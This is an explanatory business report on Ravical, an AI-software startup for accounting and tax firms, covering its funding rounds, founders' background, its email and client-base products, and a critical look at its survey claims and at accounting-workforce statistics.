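# Ravical's $17 million funding round and shared AI for accounting firms

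## How accounting firms earn money, and what Ravical sells them

Ravical, a company in Ghent and London, sells AI software to accounting and tax firms. On 29 October 2026 it announced a $17 million seed round (an early sale of shares to investors) led by the venture capital firm MMC Ventures. According to *Ravical raises $17M to bring shared AI to accounting firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), the money will pay for growth in the company's main markets of Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, and for a launch in the United States.

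Ravical's sales pitch to accounting firms starts from the claim, on its home page, that "Growth still depends on hiring." The company wants to break that link, according to Tech.eu's *Ravical raises $17M to break the link between accounting firms' growth* (2026), so that a firm can take on more work without adding staff in proportion. Whether that is possible depends on what the firm sells and how it charges.

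### Compliance, advice and the billable hour

An accounting firm charges other businesses to keep their books, prepare their accounts and tax returns, and advise them. The firms Ravical sells to usually serve small and medium-sized businesses, or SMEs. Much of what these clients buy is compliance work, which is work the law requires, such as filing annual accounts and a tax return. The work is dependable because it recurs every year, but one firm's tax return looks much like another's, and clients compare prices.

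Advisory work is advice a client chooses to buy, such as tax planning or a cash-flow forecast. Germany's Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers, BStBK (2026), points its members to succession and inheritance advice as a growing example, because many business owners of the baby-boom generation are retiring. Owners aren't legally required to buy this help, so somebody at the firm has to notice the need and raise it. The signs are often in the accounts the firm already prepares, but an adviser with eighty files and a filing deadline may not stop to look. Part of Ravical's pitch is that everyday accounting shows changes in a client's business early enough for the firm to advise on them.

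Firms traditionally charge for both by the billable hour, an hour of staff time billed to a client at a set rate. For example, a hypothetical firm has ten advisers who each record 1,400 billable hours a year, or about 30 a week over 46 working weeks. They spend the rest of their time on training, administration and finding clients. The firm charges £100 an hour.

10 advisers × 1,400 hours × £100 = £1.4 million a year

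Now suppose the owners want to double that to £2.8 million. They could employ twenty advisers, have each adviser bill 2,800 hours a year, or charge £200 an hour. Billing 2,800 hours means 61 hours a week, not counting internal work such as email. Few clients will pay £200 an hour for a tax return that a nearby firm prepares at half the price. That mostly leaves hiring, and every new adviser needs a salary, so costs rise along with income.

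Faster software does not by itself raise the income of a firm that bills strictly by the hour. If AI cuts a ten-hour job to six hours, the client's bill falls from £1,000 to £600. The firm earns £400 less until it sells the four spare hours to another client.

This is why people who sell AI to accountants tend to talk about pricing as well. Value-based pricing means charging for what work is worth to the client, not for the hours it took. If a reorganisation saves a client £20,000 in tax, a £3,000 fee may suit both sides whether the work took thirty hours or ten. With a fixed price, the firm also earns more per hour by working faster. An adviser who finishes a £1,000 job in six hours earns the firm £167 an hour.

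If every job at the invented firm took six hours instead of ten and prices held, the same ten advisers could handle £2.3 million of work a year. To reach £2.8 million, they would have to halve the time on every job. Both figures assume that the firm can find enough extra work, £1.4 million of it in the second case, and that rival firms with similar software do not cut their prices.

Ravical's chief executive, Joris Van Der Gucht, told Umesh (2026), in *Accountancy platform Ravical raises $17m in seed funding*, that a firm "wins more work from the clients it already has" when its leaders can see opportunities and risks across all its clients. Some customers say they can also add clients. Kjell Nauwelaerts, a partner at the Belgian firm V&M, says in a testimonial on Ravical's home page that the software lets V&M do this "without growing our headcount at the same pace". Ravical chose the testimonial,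 which includes no figures.

Ravical applies the same idea to its own bills, telling prospective customers that its price depends on the value it creates. The outcomes it counts include advisory opportunities identified, services delivered and overall commercial impact. Much would depend on the contract, because a firm that pays for services delivered pays after its client has bought something, while a fee tied to opportunities identified could reward Ravical for flagging many that no client wants.

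### Are accountants getting scarcer?

Ravical also argues that hiring has become harder. As Stanciuc describes the argument, demand for accountants' work is rising, fewer graduates are becoming accountants, and skilled staff are scarce. British and German figures allow a partial check of these claims.

| | Latest figure | Change on the year | Change the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy students, UK and Ireland | 156,367 (2025) | +0.9% | −0.3% |
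| Members of accountancy bodies, UK and Ireland | 418,986 (2025) | +2.5% | +0.8% |
| Tax advisers, Germany | 89,549 (January 2026) | +0.6% | −1.6% |
| Trainee tax clerks, Germany | 17,081 (2025) | −1.3% | −0.3% |

The British and Irish numbers come from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, which collects them from the professional bodies. Umesh (2026) reported the 2025 figures in *UK accountancy student numbers rise despite global decline*, and the FRC's *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2025* (2025) gives the earlier changes. "Students" here means people registered with a professional body, including school leavers and career changers, so the count is a reasonable measure of entry to the profession but not of graduate numbers. The FRC warns in *Key Facts and Trends in the Accountancy Profession 2026* (2026) that it does not check the accuracy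 of the bodies' figures.

With those cautions, the British part of the claim looks out of date. Student numbers fell for several years, but by only 0.2% in 2023 and 0.3% in 2024, and the rise in 2025 more than made up for both of those falls. The main count also leaves out the Association of Accounting Technicians, whose members typically do bookkeeping and accounts preparation. According to the FRC, the association's student numbers in the UK and Ireland grew by over 30% in 2024, although its membership shrank by nearly 2%.

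*UK accountancy firm numbers rise for first time since 2019* (Umesh, 2026) reports an analysis of official statistics by the company Rapport Digital. The UK had 40,605 accounting firms in March 2026, up 1.6% in a year but still about 7% fewer than in 2019. There are now 69 businesses for each firm, up from 62 in 2019. That looks like a surge in demand, and Rapport Digital's managing director, Ian Gargett, presents it as a rare opportunity for the remaining firms.

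The ratio of businesses to accounting firms has risen by about 11%, but if the number of firms fell by about 7% over the same period, the number of businesses can only have grown by about 3%. Most of the change comes from firms disappearing, and Gargett says many of those were bought by private equity groups or closed when their owners retired. When one firm buys another, the staff and clients usually move together, so workloads need not change. The ratio also ranges from 57 businesses per firm in London to 113 in Northern Ireland, which is hard to interpret as a measure of unmet need. Membership of the accountancy bodies grew by about 3% in two years, though many members work inside companies or have retired.

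New tax rules can raise demand for accountants even when the number of businesses doesn't grow. Gargett says Making Tax Digital, the UK tax authority's programme of digital record-keeping and reporting, is sending "millions of people looking for help". But Ravical's own surveys found that many small British businesses act on advice from AI without checking with their accountant. If that is right, accountants are no longer getting some of the questions that used to lead to advisory work, which is in tension with the company's claim that demand is rising.

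Germany fits Ravical's account better. The number of tax advisers rose slightly in 2025, but BStBK's *Berufsstatistik 2024* recorded a larger fall the year before (in a category that includes a few other licensed practitioners), so the profession has probably shrunk slightly over the two years. Entry-level recruitment is shrinking too, and the chamber calls recruiting young people a continuing challenge. The trainees in the table are apprentice *Steuerfachangestellte*, the clerks who do much of the routine work in a German tax practice. Again, most of these trainees are not graduates.

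Age may matter more than either trend. BStBK (2025) put the average age of German tax advisers at 53.6 and counted 36,379 sole practices among the country's 53,803 practices. If a sole practitioner retires without a buyer or successor, the clients have to find another firm. In BStBK (2026), published that April, the chamber's president, Hartmut Schwab, listed the shortage of skilled staff and succession among the pressures on the profession. Schwab speaks for the advisers, but a professional body has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own recruitment troubles.

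This evidence doesn't settle the question for Belgium or the Netherlands, which matters because most of the firms quoted on Ravical's home page are Belgian or Dutch. *Accounting undergraduate enrolment increases in US, data shows* (Umesh, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in accounting rose in spring 2026 in the United States, where Ravical plans to launch. That increase also points away from the "fewer graduates" claim.

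Headcounts are a weak test of scarcity, because a profession that grows by 1% a year can still be short of people if the work grows by 3%. Figures on vacancies, pay and clients turned away would be better measures. Ravical's commercial case doesn't really depend on a shrinking profession, though. The invented firm can double its staff by recruiting from its neighbours, but firms can't all do this at once. If the supply of accountants grows by only one or two per cent a year, firms as a group can add staff only at about that pace, and any faster revenue growth has to come from higher prices or more work per person.

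### One chatbot each, or one system for the firm

AI is supposed to let each person do more work. Three terms are common in this business. A language model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of text that can read and write documents and follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and data so it can carry out a task in several steps, such as opening a client's accounts, working out how much cash the client will have in March and drafting an email about it. A workflow is a fixed series of steps that agents and staff follow for one type of work, and that a firm can repeat for many clients. In a workflow for quarterly cash checks, for example, an agent might collect the figures, compare them with last year's and draft a note to any client likely to run short of cash, which an adviser would approve before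 it is sent.

ICAEW's *AI training lags for accountants* (2026) reports a global survey in which more than 80% of chartered accountants used AI at least weekly. Fewer than half had received training in it, and governance lagged behind use. This suggests that many accountants are working out for themselves what to type and which answers to trust.

Suppose, for example, that the owner of a small joinery company emails the firm to ask whether to buy a £30,000 van before or after the end of the financial year. Anna opens the email and asks her chatbot. It answers that buying before the year end brings the tax deduction forward by a year, which is generally true, and she passes this on. If Ben had opened the email, he would have given his chatbot the company's latest accounts as well. They show little cash in the bank and a second loss in a row, so an earlier deduction would save no tax yet. Ben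 would have told the owner to wait. Both chatbots worked properly, but the client's answer depended on which colleague opened the email and what that colleague thought to include.

With shared AI, the firm runs one AI system for all its staff, with common data, methods and controls. The system would find the joinery company's accounts no matter who asked. It would then check, as the firm's best tax adviser does, whether there is a profit to set the deduction against, whether there is cash, and whether a bank loan restricts new purchases. Anna and Ben would start from the same draft. Ravical sells roughly this kind of system. Its software captures how a firm's most experienced people judge cases and applies that approach to all the firm's clients.

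Van Der Gucht argues for shared AI by saying that when employees each use their own assistant, "the individual gets better, but the firm doesn't". He seems right about consistency, since whatever Ben has learned about vans and loss-making companies stays with Ben and leaves when he does. But the claim goes too far when applied to money. If ten advisers with separate chatbots each save four hours a week, and the firm charges fixed prices, it has forty more hours to sell each week. Separate assistants can therefore also help a firm increase its income without hiring more people, provided it finds a use for the time.

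Sharing a method can also spread mistakes. When Anna gets the van question wrong, one client receives poor advice, but if the mistake is in the firm's common method, every client with a similar question may receive the same poor advice. Advisers may also be slower to object to a draft that has the firm's authority behind it. The quality of the advice then depends heavily on who writes the method and how often somebody checks it.

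A firm could also get some of the benefit more cheaply by writing its van checklist on one page and telling all its staff to give that page, along with the client's latest accounts, to whichever chatbot they use. This might well be enough for a small office with a few dozen clients. But staff would have to remember to do it, and it would help only the clients who ask. It would not search several hundred sets of accounts for owners who should be asking about a van but haven't.

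## 2025: Ravical's founding, first funding and email software

Years before Ravical existed, accounting firms could buy software that searched all their clients' accounts for opportunities to give advice. One supplier was Ghent-based Silverfin, which Joris Van Der Gucht founded in 2013 with Tim Vandecasteele, a software architect. Ravical's other two founders also worked there. Silverfin's background helps explain much of what Ravical sells.

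### Silverfin

Van Der Gucht studied accounting and tax, then worked at the accounting firm BDO Belgium and at a finance consultancy. According to a CV published by Unifiedpost, a Belgian invoicing-software company, the BDO job involved advising businesses on their monthly and year-end closing. Closing begins once the bookkeeping is done. Someone at the firm collects the client's figures, checks them, prepares the annual accounts with working papers supporting each number, and fills in the corporation tax return. Silverfin automated large parts of this work.

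Silverfin (2021) described the product as taking financial data directly from clients' systems, storing it in one place and running it through standard templates. This required every client's figures to fit the same list of accounts. For example, if one client records diesel under "van costs" and another under "fuel", both must go under vehicle expenses. A firm could then compare all its clients, and automatic alerts flagged risks and chances "to give advice, or sell additional services".

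That is very close to what Ravical promises today. But after an alert, the adviser still has to work out what to tell the client and write the message. A language model can also draft the message, and it can read the client's emails as well as the accounts.

Ravical's other founders, Ken Bastiaensen and Benjamin Vandermarliere, had earlier co-founded Boltzmann, an AI consultancy in Ghent that built Ludwig Assistant, a tool for matching accounts automatically. Silverfin bought Boltzmann in September 2021, after working with it for more than two years. According to his Ravical profile page, Bastiaensen had worked on a bank's trading floor before that and became Silverfin's Director of AI. Vandermarliere, who has a PhD from Ghent University and had published research on financial statements, held the same post and later became Head of Product. Bastiaensen is now Ravical's chief technology officer,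 and Vandermarliere is its chief product officer.

When Silverfin was three years old, it reported just over 400 customers and €2.4 million in yearly recurring revenue, or a little under €6,000 per customer. By the time Vandecasteele left, recurring revenue had passed €37 million, according to SuperNova's *Tim Vandecasteele*, a speaker profile from a Belgian technology festival. Silverfin had close to 850 direct customers when it was sold in 2023, so the average customer was paying roughly €40,000 a year. Most of the growth came from earning more per customer. Those customers included 28 of Belgium's 30 largest accounting firms, so Van Der Gucht started Ravical with experience of selling to the firms it would need as customers.

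The buyer was Visma, a Norwegian software group. Reports of the price differ. The official announcement, Hg's *Visma strengthens position as Europe’s cloud accounting champion with acquisition of Silverfin* (2023), gives no price, and Josh White reported for Sharecast that HgCapital Trust, a fund with a stake in Silverfin, called the terms confidential. Belga News Agency's *Visma acquires cloud accounting platform Silverfin* put the price at €300 million. By May 2025 the usual figure was €320 million, as in Tech.eu's *Ravical raises €7.3M for AI ‘Virtual Employees’*. Van Der Gucht's CV lists "+300M EUR", the only figure from one of the sellers. It fits both press reports, so "more than €300 million" is the safest version. The investment firm Hg held shares in both Visma and Silverfin, so the price is a weaker guide to what an unconnected buyer would have paid.

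Vandecasteele has since started *die van de Boekhouding*, an accounting firm that relies on AI. It could compete with the accounting firms that Silverfin's other founder now sells AI to.

### The first €7.3 million

Van Der Gucht, Bastiaensen and Vandermarliere founded Ravical in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Belgian AI startup says it can automate 80% of work* (2025). On 21 May they announced a €7.3 million pre-seed round led by the venture capital firm Lakestar. A pre-seed round is usually a start-up's first sale of shares to outside investors. Geldermans (2025), writing for Pitchdrive in *Ravical Secures €7.3M to Make Expert Firms AI-First*, lists Pitchdrive, Entourage and some individual investors as the other participants. Belga News Agency's *Tech founders raise 7.3m euros for AI start-up ahead of launch* adds Syndicate One and several Ghent entrepreneurs, and says the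 team had 15 people.

In its announcement, Ravical (2025) offered "virtual employees" to accounting firms and also to tax, legal, insurance and HR firms. These AI agents combined knowledge of a profession with the firm's own know-how and information about the client. For example, an insurance broker's agent might draw on how business policies generally work, which insurers the broker prefers for restaurants, and the fact that the client's restaurant has just added a terrace.

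Ravical also promised "productisation", which means turning advice that a firm gives repeatedly into a standard package. For example, an accounting firm might offer every client over 60 the same succession review at a fixed fee. Van Der Gucht said Ravical could deliver this "almost overnight". AI can speed up the drafting, but the firm's partners still have to agree on what the review includes, what to charge and who is responsible for it.

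By the time of the announcement, Ravical had run ten pilot projects with firms of different sizes in several industries. The company was about three months old, so the pilots must have been short or started before its formal founding. The announcement did not name the firms or give any results, so the pilots are evidence of little more than the firms' curiosity.

### Could AI do 80 percent of the work?

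Headlines in May 2025 featured the figure of 80 percent, but people applied it to different kinds of work. Ravical announced that its agents could automate up to 80 percent of "professional-services work". Geldermans applied the figure to "operational workflows", and Belga News Agency to "routine advisory tasks". If an adviser works 40 hours a week and spends 15 of them on routine advisory tasks, 80 percent of all the work is 32 hours, while 80 percent of the routine tasks is 12 hours.

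Ravical offered no measurement for any of these versions. The announcement's only footnote cites a yearly benchmark of professional services firms by the research company Service Performance Insight, which found that revenue growth had fallen to 4.6%, headcount growth had slowed to 1.9%, and profits were down 36%. These figures help explain why firms might want automation, but they don't measure how much of their work AI can do. Ravical could have tested this in the pilots by recording how long each type of task took with and without the agents, including the time spent checking.

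Checking matters because the agents were designed to make suggestions, not to act on their own. At the invented firm from earlier, ten advisers bring in £1.4 million a year from ten-hour jobs at £1,000 each. If AI takes over 80 percent of every job, two hours of human work remain, and if checking the AI's part takes another two, each job needs four hours. The same ten people could then handle £3.5 million of work a year at unchanged prices. If the firm can't find that extra work, four advisers can handle its existing work.

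Van Der Gucht also told The Next Web in the same interview, "We don't expect job losses," which is hard to reconcile with an 80 percent saving. Firms could avoid job losses if clients bought far more advice than they do now, or if the saving turned out to be much smaller. Van Der Gucht's examples were fetching data from internal systems, checking the latest regulations and reading long policies. AI is well suited to all of these tasks, but few firms would spend four-fifths of the week on them.

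Van Der Gucht said that 80 percent of the work "lends itself to AI automation", a more careful claim than the headlines made. It is best read as a founder's estimate of what might be possible, and it could still prove right. Ravical's first product, in 2025, did a much smaller part of the work.

### The Inbox Agent

That product answered email. Ravical's *Launching the Inbox Agent* lists the product's main parts. In an invented example of how they work together, a bakery owner emails her accountant to ask whether she can pay her next VAT bill in instalments.

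1. The email arrives in the adviser's inbox.
2. The agent fetches client context from the firm's systems, such as the amount due, the deadline and whether the bakery paid its earlier bills on time.
3. It consults the firm's knowledge base, where a senior colleague has explained when the tax authority tends to accept instalments and what to send with the request.
4. It drafts a reply in the firm's usual tone, which here means first names and no jargon.
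5. The adviser reads the draft, corrects it and sends it.

An ordinary chatbot can do the fourth step if somebody pastes in the email, so the firm would mainly be paying for the second and third. Those two steps can also introduce errors into the draft that nobody notices, because the reply will read just as smoothly if the bakery's last payment is missing from the system.

The last step catches some of these errors and adds information the agent doesn't have. For example, the owner may have mentioned on the phone last week that she is selling the bakery, which would change the answer. Ravical acknowledged that calls, video meetings and instant messages also contain important context, and said it intended to include them later.

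The agent came with Weekly Quality Digests, reports that showed a firm's managers how many messages their teams had handled, how quickly they replied and how both had changed since the week before. The digests also showed which questions clients asked most and where replies were slowing down, without going into individual emails. A manager who saw that half the questions in March were about the same tax form could send all clients a note about it. Despite the name, most of these measures are about speed and volume, so a firm could get a good digest while giving wrong advice.

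Ravical said it started with email because most client conversations still take place there. The choice probably made commercial sense too, because lawyers, insurance brokers and accountants all answer client emails, so one product could serve every market the company was then trying to enter. Drafting emails is also fairly safe to automate, because nothing reaches the client until a person sends it.

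Ravical wrote that many tools could already draft emails and that this would soon be standard. It emphasised control instead. Firms could see how the agent had reasoned and where it had failed, and could adjust its behaviour.

Ravical's *Mailbox Add-in* describes a version of the email software for Microsoft Outlook that drafts replies and looks for sales leads in clients' messages. If a client mentions plans to expand, the software flags the email and passes it to a colleague based on who knows the client and who has time. Ravical says firms using the add-in start more advisory conversations, but doesn't say how many more.

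The Inbox Agent launched after the May funding round, probably in the second half of 2025. The launch post is undated, but Belga News Agency reported in a summer series that firms were testing the product and that a public launch was "planned soon".

### From five professions to accounting and tax

The Inbox Agent's launch post still addressed accountants, legal advisers, HR professionals and insurance brokers, so Ravical had not yet narrowed its market. It had done so by 29 October 2026, when Stanciuc described the company as an AI platform for accounting firms. Umesh wrote "tax and accounting firms" a day later.

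The change seems to have been gradual. SuperNova's *Joris Van Der Gucht*, another undated speaker profile, calls Ravical an "AI workspace" that helps firms scale their advisory work. This is close to the company's later language, but the profile still lists legal and insurance firms among the customers. Lakestar's *Ravical*, the investor's portfolio page, mentions only advisory, tax and accounting. The SuperNova profile doesn't mention HR, but neither did the opening paragraph of the May 2025 announcement, so this doesn't show that Ravical dropped HR firms first.

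Ravical most likely chose accountants because its three founders had already spent years working with accountants' data. An agent that fetches client context needs a connection to each system where a firm keeps its records, and law firms and insurance brokers use different systems from accountants. Each profession also has its own rules to learn and its own mistakes to test for. A team of 15 could hardly do all of this well for five professions at once. Accounts are also fairly standard in form, which makes it easier to search hundreds of clients for the same problem. Ravical's software for a firm's whole client base would set out to do this in May 2026.

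## October 2025 to July 2026: surveys of clients who ask AI first

On 1 October 2025, while accounting firms were still piloting its software, Ravical announced that 64% of businesses were using ChatGPT for advice before consulting their accountant. According to its press release, *Report Accounting in the age of AI* (2025), the figure came from a survey of 500 senior decision-makers at UK accounting firms, who were describing their clients. City AM's *Most businesses use ChatGPT before consulting their accountant* repeated the claim.

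A survey in May 2026 questioned the clients themselves, and its main figure was even higher, at 70%. Ravical uses both surveys to argue that accountants are losing their place as the first people a business asks about money.

### What accountants reported in 2025

The full report, Ravical's *Accounting in the Age of AI*, covers only firms with 30 or more staff. Accountants at any firm usually learn that a client has asked ChatGPT only if the client mentions it. They could underestimate how many clients ask AI first, because they never hear about those who got a good answer and didn't call. They could also overestimate the number, because they probably remember clients who recently emailed them a chatbot's reply.

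It is also unclear whether the 64% is a share of clients, as Ravical presents it, or the share of accountants who said that clients do this. In the second case, an accountant whose firm has 300 clients would count toward the 64% even if only 20 of those clients asked ChatGPT first.

Another answer makes this second reading more likely. 45% of firms said that 26% to 50% of their clients used AI for tasks accountants traditionally handled. If a similar share of those firms' clients asked ChatGPT first, the remaining firms would need to average above 75% for the overall figure to reach 64%. This is only a rough check, because asking for advice and doing bookkeeping are different uses of AI. City AM's *Accountancy firms face margin squeeze as AI disrupts compliance services* reported that 36% of firms in Ravical's April 2026 survey said clients were using AI tools first, though the question may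 have been different.

The figures on correcting AI advice are more reliable because the accountants were reporting their own work. In the October survey, 54% said they occasionally had to review or correct advice clients had received from ChatGPT, and another 20% said they frequently had to correct it. About three-quarters of the firms had therefore dealt with such advice, though the 54% could include accountants who reviewed it and found nothing wrong. The press release omitted the word "review" and also described 39% as "more than two thirds".

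None of this shows how often ChatGPT gets tax questions wrong, because clients may be more likely to show their accountant an answer they already doubt.

### The 2026 survey of businesses

The polling company Censuswide surveyed 500 owners, directors and finance managers at UK businesses that use an accounting firm. Ravical's *AI Impact on UK Accounting Clients*, published in June, is mainly about AI and the client relationship. Ravical's *The Revenue Gap in UK Accountancy Practices*, published in July, covers what clients might spend. The reports share so many figures that they almost certainly use the same survey.

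The main findings, in wording close to that of the June report, were:

| Share | What the businesses reported |
|---|---|
| 70% | They always or often act on an AI tool's financial, tax or business advice without checking it with their accountant |
| 5% | They rarely or never do this |
| 91% | They have considered switching accounting firms in the past 12 months |
| 92% | They would pay more for services they need but do not receive |
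| 33% | Their accountant is a true working partner who regularly brings ideas |
| 94% | They lost knowledge or continuity when a key contact at the firm left or changed |

The 91% includes 54% who had actively explored other firms and 37% who had only thought about it. The July report has a different 94% figure, the share who would consider moving work back to their accounting firm. Only businesses already using other providers were asked that question, but the July press release, Ravical's *UK accounting firms could unlock six-figure revenue growth*, applies the answer to all businesses.

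### Asking first or acting without checking

Ravical's blog post about the survey, *AI-first clients*, says that 70% of SMEs act on AI advice "before consulting their accountant". IT Brief UK's *UK SMEs turn to AI before accountants, survey finds* (2026) and TechRadar's *SMBs are acting on financial advice from AI chatbots* use much the same wording. The June report says "without checking", which means something different.

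Suppose the owner of the joinery company from earlier asks a chatbot about the £30,000 van, then emails the accounting firm to check the answer. The firm can still point out that the company has no profit to set the deduction against. If the owner instead buys the van without checking with the firm, the firm may find out months later, when it prepares the accounts.

Van Der Gucht told IT Brief UK that the accountant now becomes "the second opinion". That describes the owner who sends the email, but if 70% of clients really act without checking, their accountants often give no opinion.

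Ravical changed the claim again in July. In its press release, it said that 70% had acted on AI advice in the past year without first checking it, and in its report it gave 71%. Bacudo (2026), in *UK accountants could add GBP £463,000 from clients*, noted that both versions were in circulation. The one-point difference may be rounding, but acting on unchecked advice once in a year is much less than doing so always or often. If 70% do it always or often and 5% rarely or never, the other 25% presumably do it sometimes, so about 95% should have done it at least once. The June wording is probably closer to the original question, because the June report also gives a separate figure of 29% for "always".

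"Financial, tax or business advice" is also very broad. An owner who follows a chatbot's suggestion on how to word a price increase has acted on business advice, though few people would ask their accountant about that.

### Who answered, and how far the figures can be trusted

Ravical calls the respondents SMEs, but some worked at businesses with more than 250 employees, above the usual limit. Respondents reported spending an average of about £19,700 a year on accountants, with 96% spending between £5,001 and £50,000. At the invented firm's rate of £100 an hour, £5,000 buys fifty hours of work, far more than a sole trader with one tax return is likely to need. Either Censuswide mostly reached fairly large businesses, or many respondents guessed what their firm pays. In both cases, the results are a poor guide to the smallest businesses.

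Results for smaller groups within the 500 are weaker still. Ravical reports that 100% of clients who had been with their firm for less than a year always or often acted on AI advice unchecked, but it doesn't say how many such clients there were. If each had a 70% chance of giving that answer, a group of five would all give it about one time in six, while a group of fifty would be very unlikely to.

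Ravical also says that clients of the smallest and largest accounting firms bypass their accountants most. It cites the 72% of sole practitioners' clients who "always" act without checking and the 53% of top 50 firms' clients who "often" do. "Always" and "often" are different answers, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

The 94% figure for lost continuity is hard to believe as a share of all clients. Many businesses have had the same contact for years, and a sole practitioner's clients can hardly lose their main contact without losing the firm. The figure would make more sense if it covered only clients whose contact had changed.

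The reports also conflict on who provides cash-flow planning. The June report says that 52% of businesses receiving this service get it from a different firm. Lugo (2026), in *A third of accounting clients’ advisory work is going to rival firms*, published by Thomson Reuters, says that 52% get it from their own accounting firm and more than a third go elsewhere. Respondents could name more than one provider, so both could be true. But Lugo adds that cash-flow planning was the service clients were most likely to keep with their own firm, and Ravical's July report says only that "more than a third" used another provider for each service. If a majority had gone elsewhere for one of them, Ravical would have had good reason to report it. The 52% most likely refers to clients' own firms, and the June report seems to have attributed it to other firms by mistake.

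Ravical has an obvious interest in the results, because the July report tells firms to look for growth in advisory work that its software is meant to find. That interest may have influenced which questions Censuswide asked, though it doesn't make the answers false. Asking people whether they would pay for services they "need" makes it easy to say yes, and saying yes in a survey doesn't commit them to paying.

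The July press release converts these answers into "more than £463,000" of extra yearly revenue for an accounting firm. Clients said on average that they would pay 16% more, or about £3,150 each on yearly fees of £19,700. To gain £463,000, a firm would need about 147 such clients, who would already be paying it £2.9 million a year in total. The invented firm, with £1.4 million of income, would gain £224,000, but only if its clients actually paid the extra 16% and its ten advisers had time to do the work.

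For *Agents, Small and Mid-Sized Businesses Customer Survey 2025*, Campbell, Earl and colleagues (2026) interviewed 2,200 small businesses by telephone between September and November 2025 on behalf of HMRC, the UK tax authority. They found that 73% had used a tax agent or outside accountant in the past year, and 92% were satisfied with the support and advice they received. That level of satisfaction is hard to reconcile with more than half of clients actively looking at other firms, though satisfied clients can still think about leaving. HMRC's survey was also mainly about tax, so clients might be happy with their tax returns and still want help with planning.

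### How many businesses use AI for advice?

Starling Bank's survey of sole traders about using AI for tax and accounting is the closest independent check on the 70%. IT Brief UK's *Sole traders turn to AI for tax advice as rules change* (2026) reported the results in April. Other surveys cover AI more generally. Ipsos interviewed businesses between October 2025 and January 2026 for the government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), and the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published figures for June 2026.

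Two business groups have also published estimates. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports on a survey by Enterprise Nation, a small-business network whose partners included Google and the accounting-software company Sage. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports on one by the British Chambers of Commerce.

| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI |
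|---|---|---|
| Starling Bank | 1,000 sole traders | 20% regularly for tax and accounting; 26% had used it for guidance on Making Tax Digital |
| UK Business Data Survey 2026 | 4,450 businesses; AI figures cover those with digitised data | 41% for any purpose; 28% to research information |
| ONS | Businesses with ten or more employees | 35% for any purpose; 18% used language models |
| Enterprise Nation | 1,320 micro and small businesses | 21% regularly |
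| British Chambers of Commerce | Businesses, about 94% of them SMEs | 54% for any purpose |

None of these surveys measured how often businesses act on AI advice without checking it. But businesses can only act on AI advice if they use AI, and every figure in the table is below 70%. The larger size of the businesses in Ravical's sample doesn't fully explain the gap. In the government survey, 58% of businesses with 50 to 249 employees used AI for any purpose, and 39% used it to research information.

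Ravical's best defence is that business surveys miss informal use. An owner who asks ChatGPT about VAT on a personal phone may not count this as company use. The ONS makes a similar point about employees who use AI tools independently, and found that 55% of working people in Great Britain used AI for work or education. It also cites a survey of senior executives in which 71% of UK firms reported using at least one AI technology. Ravical's respondents were owners and managers answering about their own decisions, so some of the difference is probably real.

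Even so, 70% is too high an estimate for UK SMEs as a whole. It would mean that more people regularly act on AI's financial or business advice without checking it than use AI for work at all. An estimate that 20% to 30% of sole traders ask AI about tax or accounts is easier to defend, and the share is probably higher in larger businesses.

Ravical's claim about the direction of change is better supported. The British Chambers of Commerce put AI use at 35% in 2025 and 54% in 2026, and in Starling's survey 55% expected to rely more on AI advice over the coming year. An accounting firm could use the year-end meeting to ask its own clients, for example, whether they made any big decisions with a chatbot's help, though for the joinery company that might be months after the van arrived.

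## May 2026: software that works across a firm's whole client base

The Inbox Agent, Ravical's email software from 2025, could help only clients who had written to the firm. In May 2026 the company launched Workspace, which searches a firm's whole client base for work that nobody has requested. In its announcement of 6 May, Ravical (2026) said Workspace would prepare this work for an adviser to approve and help the firm decide what to charge.

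Ravical's *Introducing the Research Agent* describes an earlier tool that could already list every client affected by a change in the law, but only if an adviser thought to ask. In *Beyond Efficiency*, a post about the company's plans for 2026, Joris Van Der Gucht wrote that the next product would go from answering questions "to anticipating them".

### From a new law to an invoice

Suppose a Belgian accounting firm has 600 clients and charges €100 an hour. In October, parliament passes a law that puts a 10% charge on any money a director still owes their own company on 31 December. (Both the firm and the law are invented.) Forty of the firm's clients have lent money to a director.

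The firm has already connected Workspace to its other systems. Ravical's *Grow without the next hire* lists email, client records, document storage, and accounting and tax software, and says most firms are set up within weeks. Workspace needs several connections because no single system holds all the relevant information. The bookkeeping shows how much a director owes, while an email may mention that she is about to sell a flat and could repay the debt.

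The firm also chooses the conditions Workspace looks for, which Ravical's *Transform signals into revenue* calls triggers. Triggers can draw on emails, client milestones, outside data and changes in the law. Here the new law sets off a search of all 600 sets of books for directors' loans, which produces a list of 42 clients. Of these, 36 have a director's loan and six are errors, such as a loan to a sister company. The search misses four other clients with directors' loans because their bookkeepers recorded the loan under "other receivables".

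An adviser who checks the list can remove the six errors but can't use it to find the four missing clients. Ravical promises "Zero missed opportunities", which no search of this kind can guarantee. Ravical's *Control room* describes confidence scores for each recommendation, but a client who isn't on the list has no score. If the firm checked 50 unlisted clients by hand, it would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the four.

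Even so, finding 36 out of 40 is probably better than most firms would manage from memory. In a testimonial in Ravical's *Run AI across your accounting firm*, Arnoud Brouwer, a partner at the Dutch firm Facet, says Facet uses the software to find clients who could benefit from advice after, for example, "a change in the law", but doesn't say how many it finds.

Workspace then ranks the clients by the revenue they could bring the firm. A director who owes €80,000 faces an €8,000 charge and would probably pay for help, so that client goes near the top. Another director owes €8,000 to a company that can barely pay its suppliers. That client may need a phone call more urgently but will come near the bottom, unless the firm adds a separate trigger for companies short of cash. Our invented firm decides to offer a paid review to the 20 clients whose directors owe more than €10,000, and to send the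 others a short free email.

One of the 20 is a printing company whose director owes it €40,000. A workflow fetches the loan balance, the company's cash and profits, and recent emails. It calculates the €4,000 charge and compares ways to clear the loan. The director could repay it from savings, or with a dividend or bonus from the company, which the director would owe tax on. Workspace also picks a suitable specialist, here the partner who advises on owners' pay, and drafts an email with links to the relevant law.

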